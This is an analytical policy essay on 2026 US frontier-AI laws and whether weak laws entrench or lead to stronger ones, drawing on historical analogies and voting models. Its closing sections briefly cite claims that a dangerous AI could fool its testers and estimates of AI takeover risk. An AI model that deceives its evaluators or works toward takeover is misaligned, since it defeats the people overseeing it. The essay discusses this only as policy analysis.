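The July bill would also have limited the federal government. Its emergency orders would have been the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, as it seems to have done with Anthropic's models in June. A developer could have demanded a hearing and then challenged a final order in court. The federal government would have lost real power, though that power was arbitrary and had no published criteria.

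Congress didn't act on the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees in July and had taken no further action by early September. By September 17, the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills its committees had approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act again, this time to let states keep stricter laws.

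| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which state laws would fall? | Any that specifically regulate AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stricter state laws would survive |
| For how long? | Three years | Indefinitely | Not applicable |
| Did a Republican back it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row suggests that the ceiling was there to win Republican support. The July bill had three Republican sponsors, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted none for the revised version in December. Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start, and Trahan had accepted it to get a bipartisan bill. With Democrats about to take control of Congress, she had less reason to make that concession, though a Republican president could still veto the bill.

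### Is a weak national law as bad as none?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as no regulation. Its main example is a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. It says such a law would legitimize the industry's behavior and let business continue as usual. The institute wants outright bans on the worst abuses, testing before deployment, limits on companies' use of personal data, and antitrust enforcement.

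Supporters of a single national standard make several arguments. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan wrote that only a bipartisan law would survive changes of government. They also argued that AI's risks cross state lines because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and sell them in all fifty, as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House had gone further in March, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Obernolte's office also raised the concern that companies will face a patchwork of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

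Bullock's argument for federal action is the strongest of these. Federal agencies have decades of experience in writing technical rules, which no state can match. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions superficially. California has no realistic way to demand a better framework, but a federal department with the power to set minimum standards could demand one. Building that expertise takes years, so Bullock wants the government to start before it urgently needs it.

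Most of these arguments support federal duties but not a ban on stricter state ones. A federal minimum would protect people in all fifty states just as well as a federal maximum. Only the objection to a patchwork of state laws supports a maximum, and the patchwork is modest so far because New York rewrote its law from California's text. It could get worse. If ten states each demanded a different audit of the same model, companies would spend a lot of money proving the same thing ten times, and the few competent auditors would have less time for other work.

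Whether AI Now's claim is right depends on how strong the federal law is and how fast state laws would have improved without it. Suppose, with invented scores, that state laws protect people at level 4 in 2027 and would improve by one level a year, while a federal law fixes protection at 6. Compared with leaving the states alone, the federal law makes a difference of

2027: +2, 2028: +1, 2029: 0, 2030: −1, 2031: −2.

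If the ceiling expires after three years, the law leaves people better off by a total of 3. If it doesn't, the early gain is gone by the end of 2031, and every later year adds to the loss. A federal law at level 4 would never bring a gain, which is the case AI Now describes.

The July bill is better than AI Now's example because it includes audits and a power to suspend models. Commerce would also have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, so the federal requirements could change over time. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar point in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praising the bill for licensing expert assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. But a Commerce Department that thought the risks exaggerated could use this flexibility to leave the requirements low for years, and states could do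 nothing about it.

### The cigarette label of 1965

American cigarette law shows how this kind of bargain can develop over decades. In 1964 the surgeon general reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements. The tobacco companies expected states to add their own rules and preferred to deal with Congress. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a single mild sentence on each packet, warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". It barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packets and, until July 1969, from requiring warnings in advertisements.

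As that date approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed banning cigarette commercials on radio and television. Congress had to act, and in 1970 it banned the commercials and strengthened the packet warning. The weak law of 1965 therefore delayed stronger federal action by only about five years, and its expiry date helped bring that action about.

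The 1970 law was much worse for the states, prohibiting them indefinitely from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on that prohibition to strike down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds. Congress loosened the prohibition on states in 2009.

The three-year ceiling in the June draft resembles the temporary limit on advertising rules, and the FRONTIER Act's ceiling resembles the permanent one. The comparison with cigarettes isn't exact, because a one-sentence label is much weaker than an annual audit, and in 1965 the government already had two independent commissions willing to push for more. Under the FRONTIER Act, the main AI regulator would be an official appointed by the commerce secretary. That official would find it harder than an independent commission would to defy an administration that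 wanted to leave the industry alone.

No federal law so far limits how strictly states can regulate AI, and threats to impose such a limit haven't stopped them. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months after President Trump warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so. California's SB 53 does preempt local rules for frontier models, but cities were unlikely to write many anyway.

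### Promises that satisfy the public

Companies' promises may make a law seem less necessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using voluntary programs in which companies limit the damage they do to the environment. They ran experiments to see how learning about these programs affected demand for regulation among three groups that often call for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of the conservation group Audubon.

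Fairly modest programs dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. Unsurprisingly, a voter who rarely thinks about pollution might relax on hearing that companies are addressing it. The result for activists and officials is more worrying, because they could be expected to notice how little such programs require.

The effect depended on how many companies took part. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues found it only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published version, they made the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all of them joined. So a program that leaves out a few companies might still reduce demand for a law, but by less. This makes sense, because a company that refuses to join shows that the program binds only volunteers. The importance of full participation also gives an industry that wants to avoid regulation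 a reason to recruit its least responsible members, which could make the program more useful.

The AI industry has come fairly close to meeting that condition. Most leading American developers signed the White House and Seoul commitments, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, did not sign the Seoul commitments.

Officials kept acting on AI after companies made their earlier promises, which suggests the promises had not satisfied them. President Biden issued his executive order three months after the first White House commitments, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months after the Seoul commitments. The White House accord of September 2026 is more likely to have prevented a stronger measure, because the Senate talks on blocking dangerous models had stalled by the day the companies signed it. But the senators reportedly disagreed about testing, and Congress had other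 serious bills before it by December. The accord may have reduced the White House's interest in a law without much affecting legislators.

Some of this legislation might have been stronger without the promises, and a list of dates can't rule that out. A better test would repeat the experiment on AI policy. Researchers could tell some participants about the companies' safety frameworks, tell others that the companies had made no promises, and ask both groups whether they wanted licensing. They could also vary how many companies had signed, and ask again after describing an incident like the Hugging Face hack. Malhotra and colleagues studied how people respond to news of a program, and those opinions may change after the program's first public failure.

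Company action can also increase support for public measures. In a 2021 study of American attitudes to climate change, Gillis, Vandenbergh and colleagues found that private companies' efforts could increase support for reducing emissions, particularly among conservatives. One explanation is that some people doubt a problem exists because they dislike the government's remedy for it, and they take the problem more seriously once businesses do. Support for reducing emissions is broader than support for a particular law, so the study doesn't directly contradict the one by Malhotra and colleagues. The two results may also apply to different people, since a company's promise could reassure those who already want regulation and convince doubters that there is a problem to regulate.

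Trahan's account fits the more hopeful result. She says Anthropic's announcement about Mythos, which no law had required the company to make in such detail, moved her to sponsor a bill. But the announcement was a warning rather than a promise to behave well. A company that says its product is dangerous probably creates more demand for regulation than one that says it has the danger under control.

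### When a weak law becomes the fallback

A weak law can make a stronger one harder to pass even if nobody changes their mind about AI. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal explained why in 1978 with their *agenda-setter model*. They later applied it to school budgets in Oregon, where spending fell back to an amount set by formula if voters rejected the proposed budget. The worse that amount was for the schools, the larger the budget officials could persuade voters to accept.

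The model places every possible law on a scale of strictness. A sponsor proposes one bill, and a deciding voter, such as the legislator whose vote completes a majority, either accepts it or leaves the existing law in force. The voter therefore accepts any bill closer to their own ideal than the existing law is.

Suppose the deciding voter would like a law at 6 and there is no law, which counts as 0. The existing situation is 6 away from the ideal, so any bill above 0 and below 12 can pass. Once a weak law stands at 4, the existing situation is only 2 away, and the voter accepts nothing outside the range from 4 to 8. In general,

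strictest bill that can pass = 2 × (voter's ideal) − (existing law).

The table shows what happens to a sponsor who wants a law at 10.

| Existing law | Bills that can pass | Best the sponsor can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Between 0 and 12 | 10 |
| 2 | Between 2 and 10 | Just under 10 |
| 4 | Between 4 and 8 | Just under 8 |
| 6 | None | 6, the existing law |

A token law at 2 does almost nothing to stop this sponsor from passing a stronger one later, because the deciding voter is still unhappy with it. A law at 6 leaves the sponsor unable to pass anything stronger, because the voter already has exactly what they want. In this model, a decent compromise does more to prevent a strong law than an empty gesture does, although people who fear entrenchment often worry most about empty gestures.

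Existing law also affects whether a bill reaches a vote. When there is no law, a committee chair who wants one at 3 would bring a bill forward. Once the law is at 4, only stricter bills can pass, so the chair will refuse to schedule them.

The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. If legislators can amend the bill freely, they will move it to the deciding voter's ideal of 6 whatever the existing law is, and the sponsor gains nothing from a bad fallback. The deciding voter can also change their mind. Each point by which the voter's ideal rises adds two points to the strictest bill that can pass, while each point of existing law takes away only one. If a serious incident moved the voter from 6 to 8, the limit with a weak law at 4 would be

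2 × 8 − 4 = 12,

the same as it was before the weak law passed. A weak law therefore blocks a stronger one mainly when opinion stays still, and opinion about AI did not stay still in 2026.

A governor with a veto is like a deciding voter who must accept or reject the whole bill. Newsom rejected SB 1047 when the alternative was no law, then accepted the weaker SB 53 a year later. A future sponsor in California must offer a bill the governor prefers to SB 53, which is harder than offering one the governor prefers to no law. Newsom's last term ends in January 2027, however, and his successor may want stricter rules. No comparable bill has failed since SB 53 passed, so it is too early to say whether SB 53 has made such a bill harder to pass.

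The federal debate provides some evidence of the effect. Bullock describes a common view that the June draft's disclosure and audit duties would add little because California, New York and Illinois already had similar ones. People who hold this view are comparing the bill with existing state laws rather than with no rules. Bullock thinks they are mistaken because federal rules could be much more precise, but the state laws had made a federal law harder to argue for.

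State laws probably also strengthened the federal bills. Each new state law makes the existing situation worse for people who mainly want uniform rules, so they will concede more to end it. In 2025, Obernolte supported a moratorium that gave almost nothing in return. A year later, with laws in force or on the way in three large states, he offered audits, incident reports and fines of up to $1 million a day. Mythos had alarmed Washington in the meantime, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the state laws.

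The administration's actions also changed what happens if no federal law passes. Since June 2026, the alternative has been case-by-case control by officials, which some people on the right consider far too strict. Staff of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had criticized that practice, were among the FRONTIER Act's most enthusiastic supporters. If a deciding voter's preferred level of strictness is 6 and the voter puts current practice at 10, the voter will prefer any bill between 2 and 10 to current practice. Strict interim controls can therefore help a fairly weak law pass, including one that removes the government's power to repeat what it did in June.

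## Do weak measures lead to stronger ones?

The clearest AI case of a weak measure leading to a stronger one is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Illinois legislators took the disclosure requirements that California and New York had passed and added the annual independent audits that both states had dropped. The earlier laws made this easier. But Illinois had no weak law of its own to strengthen, and California and New York still don't require audits. Models also became much more capable in 2026, which might have led to stronger laws anyway.

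Ratcheting could work in four ways:

- A weak law supplies text. Legislators elsewhere can copy definitions that lawyers and lobbyists have already fought over, and spend their effort on what to add.
- Companies that already comply lose less from the next rule, and may want their rivals to bear the same costs.
- The government hires people who understand the subject and can later write and enforce harder rules.
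- Mandatory reports reveal dangers that legislators didn't know about.

Politicians can also use the text of an existing law to weaken a bill. Governor Hochul drew on California's law to dilute the RAISE Act before Illinois legislators used it to write a stronger law.

### What Illinois added

Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that legislators modeled SB 315 on the two earlier laws. The bill uses SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and New York's maximum fines. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0.

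The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. A developer that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

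The audit checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is any good. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls the requirement relatively modest and points out that some developers' promises, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", are too vague to audit.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bans payment that depends on the result. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient, and Illinois has no accreditation system to counter that incentive. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. That is understandable for model weights, but it could make a long audit very slow.

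Illinois legislators weakened the bill before passing it. Schweikert reports that they moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. In the final law, some duties begin in 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a framework don't begin until 2028.

They also copied some of California's gaps. Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI would probably not have had to tell Illinois about the Hugging Face hack either. The House passed the bill in May, two months before the hack showed what the definition missed.

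### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In April 2026 it backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that experts told Fortune (2026) took a markedly weak approach to corporate liability for catastrophes. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, later called its blanket support for the bill an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. By late May, OpenAI had endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315.

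OpenAI's stated reason was a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, credited California with the disclosure framework, New York with showing that other states could adopt it, and Illinois with adding verification. This closely describes ratcheting, but OpenAI wanted the process to stop at some point, and the same post warned of "policy creep" if states kept adding requirements.

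Anthropic, which told WIRED it was the first AI lab to support the bill, wanted "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet". That fits its 2025 argument that competition tempts developers to cut back voluntary safety work.

Both companies already published safety frameworks, so for them the law mainly added the cost of an auditor. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit the requirements of Illinois, California and New York, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The firm thinks a single compliance program can cover all three states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* likewise advises developers to start from the material they prepared for California and New York.

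Large companies may also support stricter rules out of self-interest, because their competitors can't afford to comply. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, made this point to Quiroz-Gutierrez in August about OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53, though he added that the protections might still be necessary. This argument applies only weakly to SB 315, because startups with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an auditor.

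Not everyone who was already complying elsewhere supported the bill, despite the lower costs. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google and Amazon, asked legislators to reject it. The group's chief executive complained to WIRED about "untested auditors" and a system with liability but no standards.

### What the earlier laws contributed

Copied text is easy to document. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms in the three laws. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had suggested in October that SB 53 could become a blueprint for other states, which is better evidence than an after-the-fact explanation.

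SB 53 as passed contained no audit clause, but its July 2025 draft did. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the draft would have required developers to "annually retain" an independent auditor with access to any materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The Illinois act uses both phrases. Its drafters seem to have taken the audit requirement from the abandoned draft and most of the rest from SB 53 as passed. If so, the failed stronger proposal contributed as much to the Illinois act as the weaker law did.

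Voluntary testing had meanwhile weakened one of the main arguments against audits, that nobody could carry them out. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said that legislators looked into this and found that a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms, could do the work, so they were "comfortable keeping it in the bill", Schweikert reports. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told WIRED that developers might hire one of the four big accounting firms or research groups such as METR. METR and similar groups gained much of their experience through the voluntary arrangements of 2023 to 2025.

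Expertise inside state governments has had less time to grow. New York's new office starts enforcing its law in January 2027, and Illinois gave the job to its emergency management agency. CAISI, a federal body, is a better example. It survived the revocation of Biden's executive order, and the Great American AI Act would have had it license auditors. Without CAISI, the bill's sponsors would have had to design a new agency.

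Mandatory reports have so far revealed almost nothing to the public, since California keeps them confidential and its definition excluded the Hugging Face hack. Safety frameworks have revealed a little more. In August, OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for autonomous hacking, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A company that has defined "critical" in advance will find it harder to describe such a result as routine progress. The following month, Lehane cited Astra's capabilities as one reason policy had to move faster.

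Illinois's law also requires the state, from 2029, to report on incidents every year and recommend any changes to the act. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary called this a feedback loop in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. However, legislators can ignore the recommendations, and the reports they learn from will leave out harmless near misses.

### California and New York since

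California legislators tried several times to require AI audits. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed the state's recent AI bills and found that none had become law with an audit requirement intact. The committee thought the main obstacle was the lack of any system for deciding who could audit and by what standards. Trade associations had called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

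Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 was supposed to supply that system. In the July version, a state commission would write minimum standards for AI audits and stricter ones for developers that wanted to show they did better. On August 24, McNerney dropped the commission and both sets of standards, and made clear that no developer had to hire an auditor. The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed these changes but still opposed the bill, partly because California would certify auditors before deciding which audits to require. If the state accepted both this objection and the trade associations' complaint that there are no qualified auditors to carry out required audits, it could neither require audits nor certify auditors.

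Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, along with AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. The announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that it was a first step toward a system with "more required or expected audits".

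SB 813 might become stricter in practice without another vote. It makes a developer's audit to a recognized standard relevant in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will then feel obliged to get audits to protect themselves in court, an effect that supporters of audits would welcome.

A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on July 29 would strengthen the RAISE Act by requiring annual outside verification, and in several respects it goes further than Illinois. The verifier would check whether the company had redacted too much and whether its public statements contradicted the findings. Officials could inspect the unredacted report. From 2029, only state-accredited verifiers could do the work. The bill went to a committee, and New York does not require audits.

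### From company policy to legal duty

Safety frameworks have gained more legal force than audits have. They began in 2023 as voluntary company policies, and by January 2026 both the EU and California had attached legal duties to them.

The voluntary stage probably mattered here, because legislators had seen that companies could write frameworks. A company that had promised one at Seoul could hardly argue that the duty was impossible to meet.

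The EU's version gives officials more room than California's to ask for better precautions without new legislation, if they are willing to use it. The AI Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks, so a developer can't comply just by writing an undemanding policy and following it, as it largely can in California.

A legal penalty for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its main promise to stop. It gave other reasons, and nothing shows that the fines influenced it. Still, a lawyer advising a developer in 2026 would prefer a vague framework, so making company policies legally binding could weaken them unless the law also sets a minimum.

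In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the voluntary EU code or had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, according to PYMNTS. Under that proposal, a company could have met a state duty through a testing agreement that it was free to end. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules require audits at least as strict.

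### Small requests and large ones

Psychologists have studied a simple form of ratcheting since the 1960s. Freedman and Fraser (1966) asked California homeowners to put a large, ugly road safety sign on their lawns. About 17% of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already agreed to display a tiny sign on the same subject. The usual explanation for this *foot-in-the-door effect* is that people who have done a small favor for a cause come to see themselves as its supporters.

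Later experiments found a much smaller foot-in-the-door effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) combined the results and concluded that the effect was real but small. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. The research also concerns a second request to the same person, and Illinois legislators had never agreed to a first request. California legislators had agreed to one, but in 2026 they passed only a voluntary system.

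Climate policy is a closer comparison. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) found that governments had often subsidized renewable energy before they put a price on carbon. The subsidies created companies that would profit from stricter rules and lobbied for them. *Sequencing to Ratchet up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea using Germany and California as examples. It argues that an early policy helps if it removes a particular barrier to the next one, such as high costs, powerful opponents or an agency that lacks the skills.

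Weak policies that create no such supporters may make stronger ones less likely. In six experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax look less costly.

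By this reasoning, Illinois's audit law has a better chance of leading to stronger rules than California's disclosure law, SB 53, did. An audit law creates a profession that depends on audits and will probably want more of them, whereas a disclosure law mainly creates work for compliance departments, which have no particular interest in stricter rules. But auditors may resist changes that would hurt their business, such as letting a regulator choose the auditor.

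### Two laws that grew

The US Civil Rights Act of 1957 was heavily weakened in the Senate. The original bill would have let the attorney general sue to protect a wide range of civil rights, including the right to attend a desegregated school. The final law mainly let him sue over voting rights, added a civil rights division to the Justice Department and created a commission to study civil rights.

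The voting provisions achieved little directly. The division had to sue county by county, and the Supreme Court later noted that a single case could take 6,000 hours of preparation. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 4.4% in 1954 to only 6.4% in 1964. But the lawsuits produced detailed proof that suing county by county was too slow, and the division had the lawyers to draft and enforce a better law. Congress restored the power to sue over schools in 1964. In 1965 it let federal officials register voters, which was similar to what the commission had proposed in 1959.

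The protests in Birmingham and Selma, which millions of Americans watched on television, changed what Congress would pass. The 1957 act helped by giving the government staff and evidence to use once that happened, but it does not deserve most of the credit for the stronger laws. People in Mississippi waited eight years for those laws, a serious harm even though the weak act proved useful.

The ozone treaties grew stronger within seven years. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised research and cooperation but no cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them to halve their use of CFCs, the main ones, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the date forward to 1996.

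The Montreal Protocol was easy to strengthen. Scientists had to reassess the evidence at least every four years, and a large majority of the parties could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without every country ratifying a new treaty. AI laws have no mechanism as easy to use. Illinois's annual reports resemble the protocol's scientific reviews, but only the legislature can act on them.

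Here too, events outside the treaties mattered a great deal. Scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the Vienna Convention, and manufacturers were developing substitutes for CFCs. The UN climate convention of 1992 was also meant to start as a weak treaty and add binding limits later. Without cheap substitutes for fossil fuels, global emissions kept rising for decades.

People also remember these examples because the weak laws grew stronger. A fair test would start with a list of weak laws and count how many had become stronger ten or twenty years later.

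### Was it the laws or the models?

More capable models may be the common cause of the Illinois law, the stronger federal bills and OpenAI's change of position, and the weak laws may have contributed little. Some of the people involved give similar explanations. Didech told NBC News that the technology was developing so fast that states had "no choice but to step in", according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*. In June, Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency because the dangers had become real. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen", OpenAI now supported some California bills it had not endorsed before.

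Part of this explanation doesn't fit the timeline in Illinois. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on July 21, two weeks after Pritzker signed SB 315, so the hack can't have caused the law. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos in April could have influenced the votes in May. But California legislators had added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025, well before Mythos, so some legislators wanted audits without any such warning.

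A third explanation is that Illinois had a different governor. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul had insisted on California's weaker text. Pritzker promised to sign SB 315 the day it passed the House. If Pritzker had been governor of California in 2025, SB 53 might have kept its audits, and SB 315 would not then be seen as the next step.

To separate the weak laws from the news, one could compare states that already had a disclosure law with similar states that had none, before and after the jump in capabilities. Both groups heard the same news. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of states requiring audits rose from 10% to 50% where there was a disclosure law and from 5% to 30% where there wasn't. The news would account for the second rise, and the weak laws for the difference:

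(50 − 10) − (30 − 5) = 15 percentage points.

There are far too few real cases to test this. Only California and New York had such laws at the start of 2026, and neither has added compulsory audits, while Illinois adopted them with no earlier law. Taken at face value, this slightly favors entrenchment, as the agenda-setter model would predict, because a legislature with no law has more to gain from a strong bill. But legislators who have just passed one contested AI law may also need a year or two before they take up another.

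The comparison is also flawed because states copy each other. Illinois had no disclosure law but benefited from California's text, so it doesn't show what a state would have done if SB 53 had never existed. An experiment could measure the effect of having a text to copy. An organization that promotes AI safety bills could randomly choose which state legislators receive a complete model bill along with briefings about new capabilities, and which receive only the briefings. If the legislators who received the bill introduced more bills with audits, the text would have had an effect beyond that of the briefings. To learn whether a state's own weak law helps or hinders stronger legislation, researchers will have to wait for more states to pass weak laws and see which states later strengthen them.

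## Is a diluted adoption a success, and when is one worth accepting?

Advocates have to decide whether to support a weakened bill long before anyone knows whether such laws grow stronger. A diluted law is usually worth accepting if it does some good by itself and leaves legislators free to go further. But someone who thinks only a halt to AI development can prevent disaster gains almost nothing from the law itself, so their decision depends on whether it makes a halt more or less likely.

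### Who counts a weak law as a success?

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that weak rules are good and strong ones are a lot better. He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. He thinks mandatory testing has only a small chance of catching a catastrophe in advance, because an AI able to kill everyone could also fool its testers. He supports weak rules mainly for what they might lead to. A ban would require officials to know who can build advanced AI, and a weak law can start that monitoring. If an AI did something frightening but survivable, published tests and protected whistleblowers would make the incident harder to hide, and governments might then act.

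Dickens is less impressed by some of the measures that governments adopted. He can't see what advance disclosure of large training runs, a central part of Biden's 2023 order, would achieve by itself. He also thinks incident reporting relies too much on luck, since an incident may never happen, or nobody may notice one until it is too late.

Other people think regulation should begin with disclosure, so they don't regard a disclosure law as a failed attempt at something else. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Many legislators seem to agree. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites bills from five states, including Michigan and Massachusetts,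 as signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

Bailey's argument is a good reason not to write test methods into a statute, where they would soon be out of date. It doesn't justify most of the cuts to SB 53, because neither the audits nor the duty to report stolen weights required the legislature to write technical rules. Supporters who call disclosure a starting point but can't say what would persuade them to go further are defending it as the end point.

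Some critics of SB 1047 thought the cuts fixed flaws in the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argued that the bill's threshold would become obsolete unless other measures could be added to it, and that it might then cover routine development while missing small, efficiently trained models that were just as dangerous. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) recounts that critics also complained of vague requirements, underfunded state enforcement and burdens on small open-source developers.

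A few critics think strong rules would be dangerous, in which case a weaker law would be better. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the research group fast.ai, warns that controls on the models themselves could concentrate power so severely that society collapses. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* predicts that rules will almost certainly aim at the wrong things and draw effort away from useful safety work.

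Salib, a law professor who is skeptical of AI regulation in general, has a good reply to the more ordinary complaints, which is that they would defeat any law. Every law contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of resources, and most compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. He thinks it makes sense to reject a decent bill only if you can describe a better one and have reason to think legislators will offer it.

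Events since June 2025, when Salib wrote this in defense of New York's RAISE Act, mostly support him. California and New York both ended up with weaker laws than the bills critics had attacked. As the Carnegie Endowment noted, the new bills dropped developers' liability, one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047. But SB 53 left one of the critics' better objections unanswered by keeping the fixed computing threshold, which only the legislature can change.

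Salib compares a bill with having no law, while people who want a binding halt compare it with what they think the danger requires. By that standard, every AI law so far has failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, takes this view. If such an AI would kill everyone, making its developer publish a safety framework first would not prevent those deaths.

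A halt is also hard to define. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. It's unclear whether this includes a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition. A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but developers could get around it as they learned to train dangerous models with less.

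### Does protection rise steadily or only past a threshold?

Much of this dispute is about how protection increases as rules get stricter. If protection rises in proportion to strictness, a law a tenth as strict gives about a tenth of the protection. If protection appears only past some threshold, a weak law gives almost none, and a fairly strong one may not give much more.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* argues for the threshold through a fictional dialogue about a startup that builds trading drones. A security expert says that good advice multiplies a project's odds of success rather than adding a fixed number of percentage points. The startup's odds are a million to one against. A few tips might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

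The table applies the same fivefold increase in the odds to other starting chances of success. A 15% chance, for example, is odds of 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying by five gives odds of 0.88, which is a chance of 0.88 / 1.88, or 47%.

| Chance of success before | Chance after a fivefold improvement in the odds |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 15% | 47% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 95% | 99% |

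The improvement adds almost nothing in the first row and more than 30 points in the middle of the table. So the threshold view depends heavily on how bad things are to begin with, and the dialogue simply assumes they are hopeless.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort to prevent one, and at 7% with the most political will. Several plans lie between these extremes, including one in which a small team inside a company gets limited computing power for safety work. By these figures, even almost no effort leaves a 25% chance of avoiding a takeover, which is high enough for modest improvements to help a lot. But these are one researcher's estimates, and his scenarios differ in effort and political will, which are only loosely related to how strict a law is.

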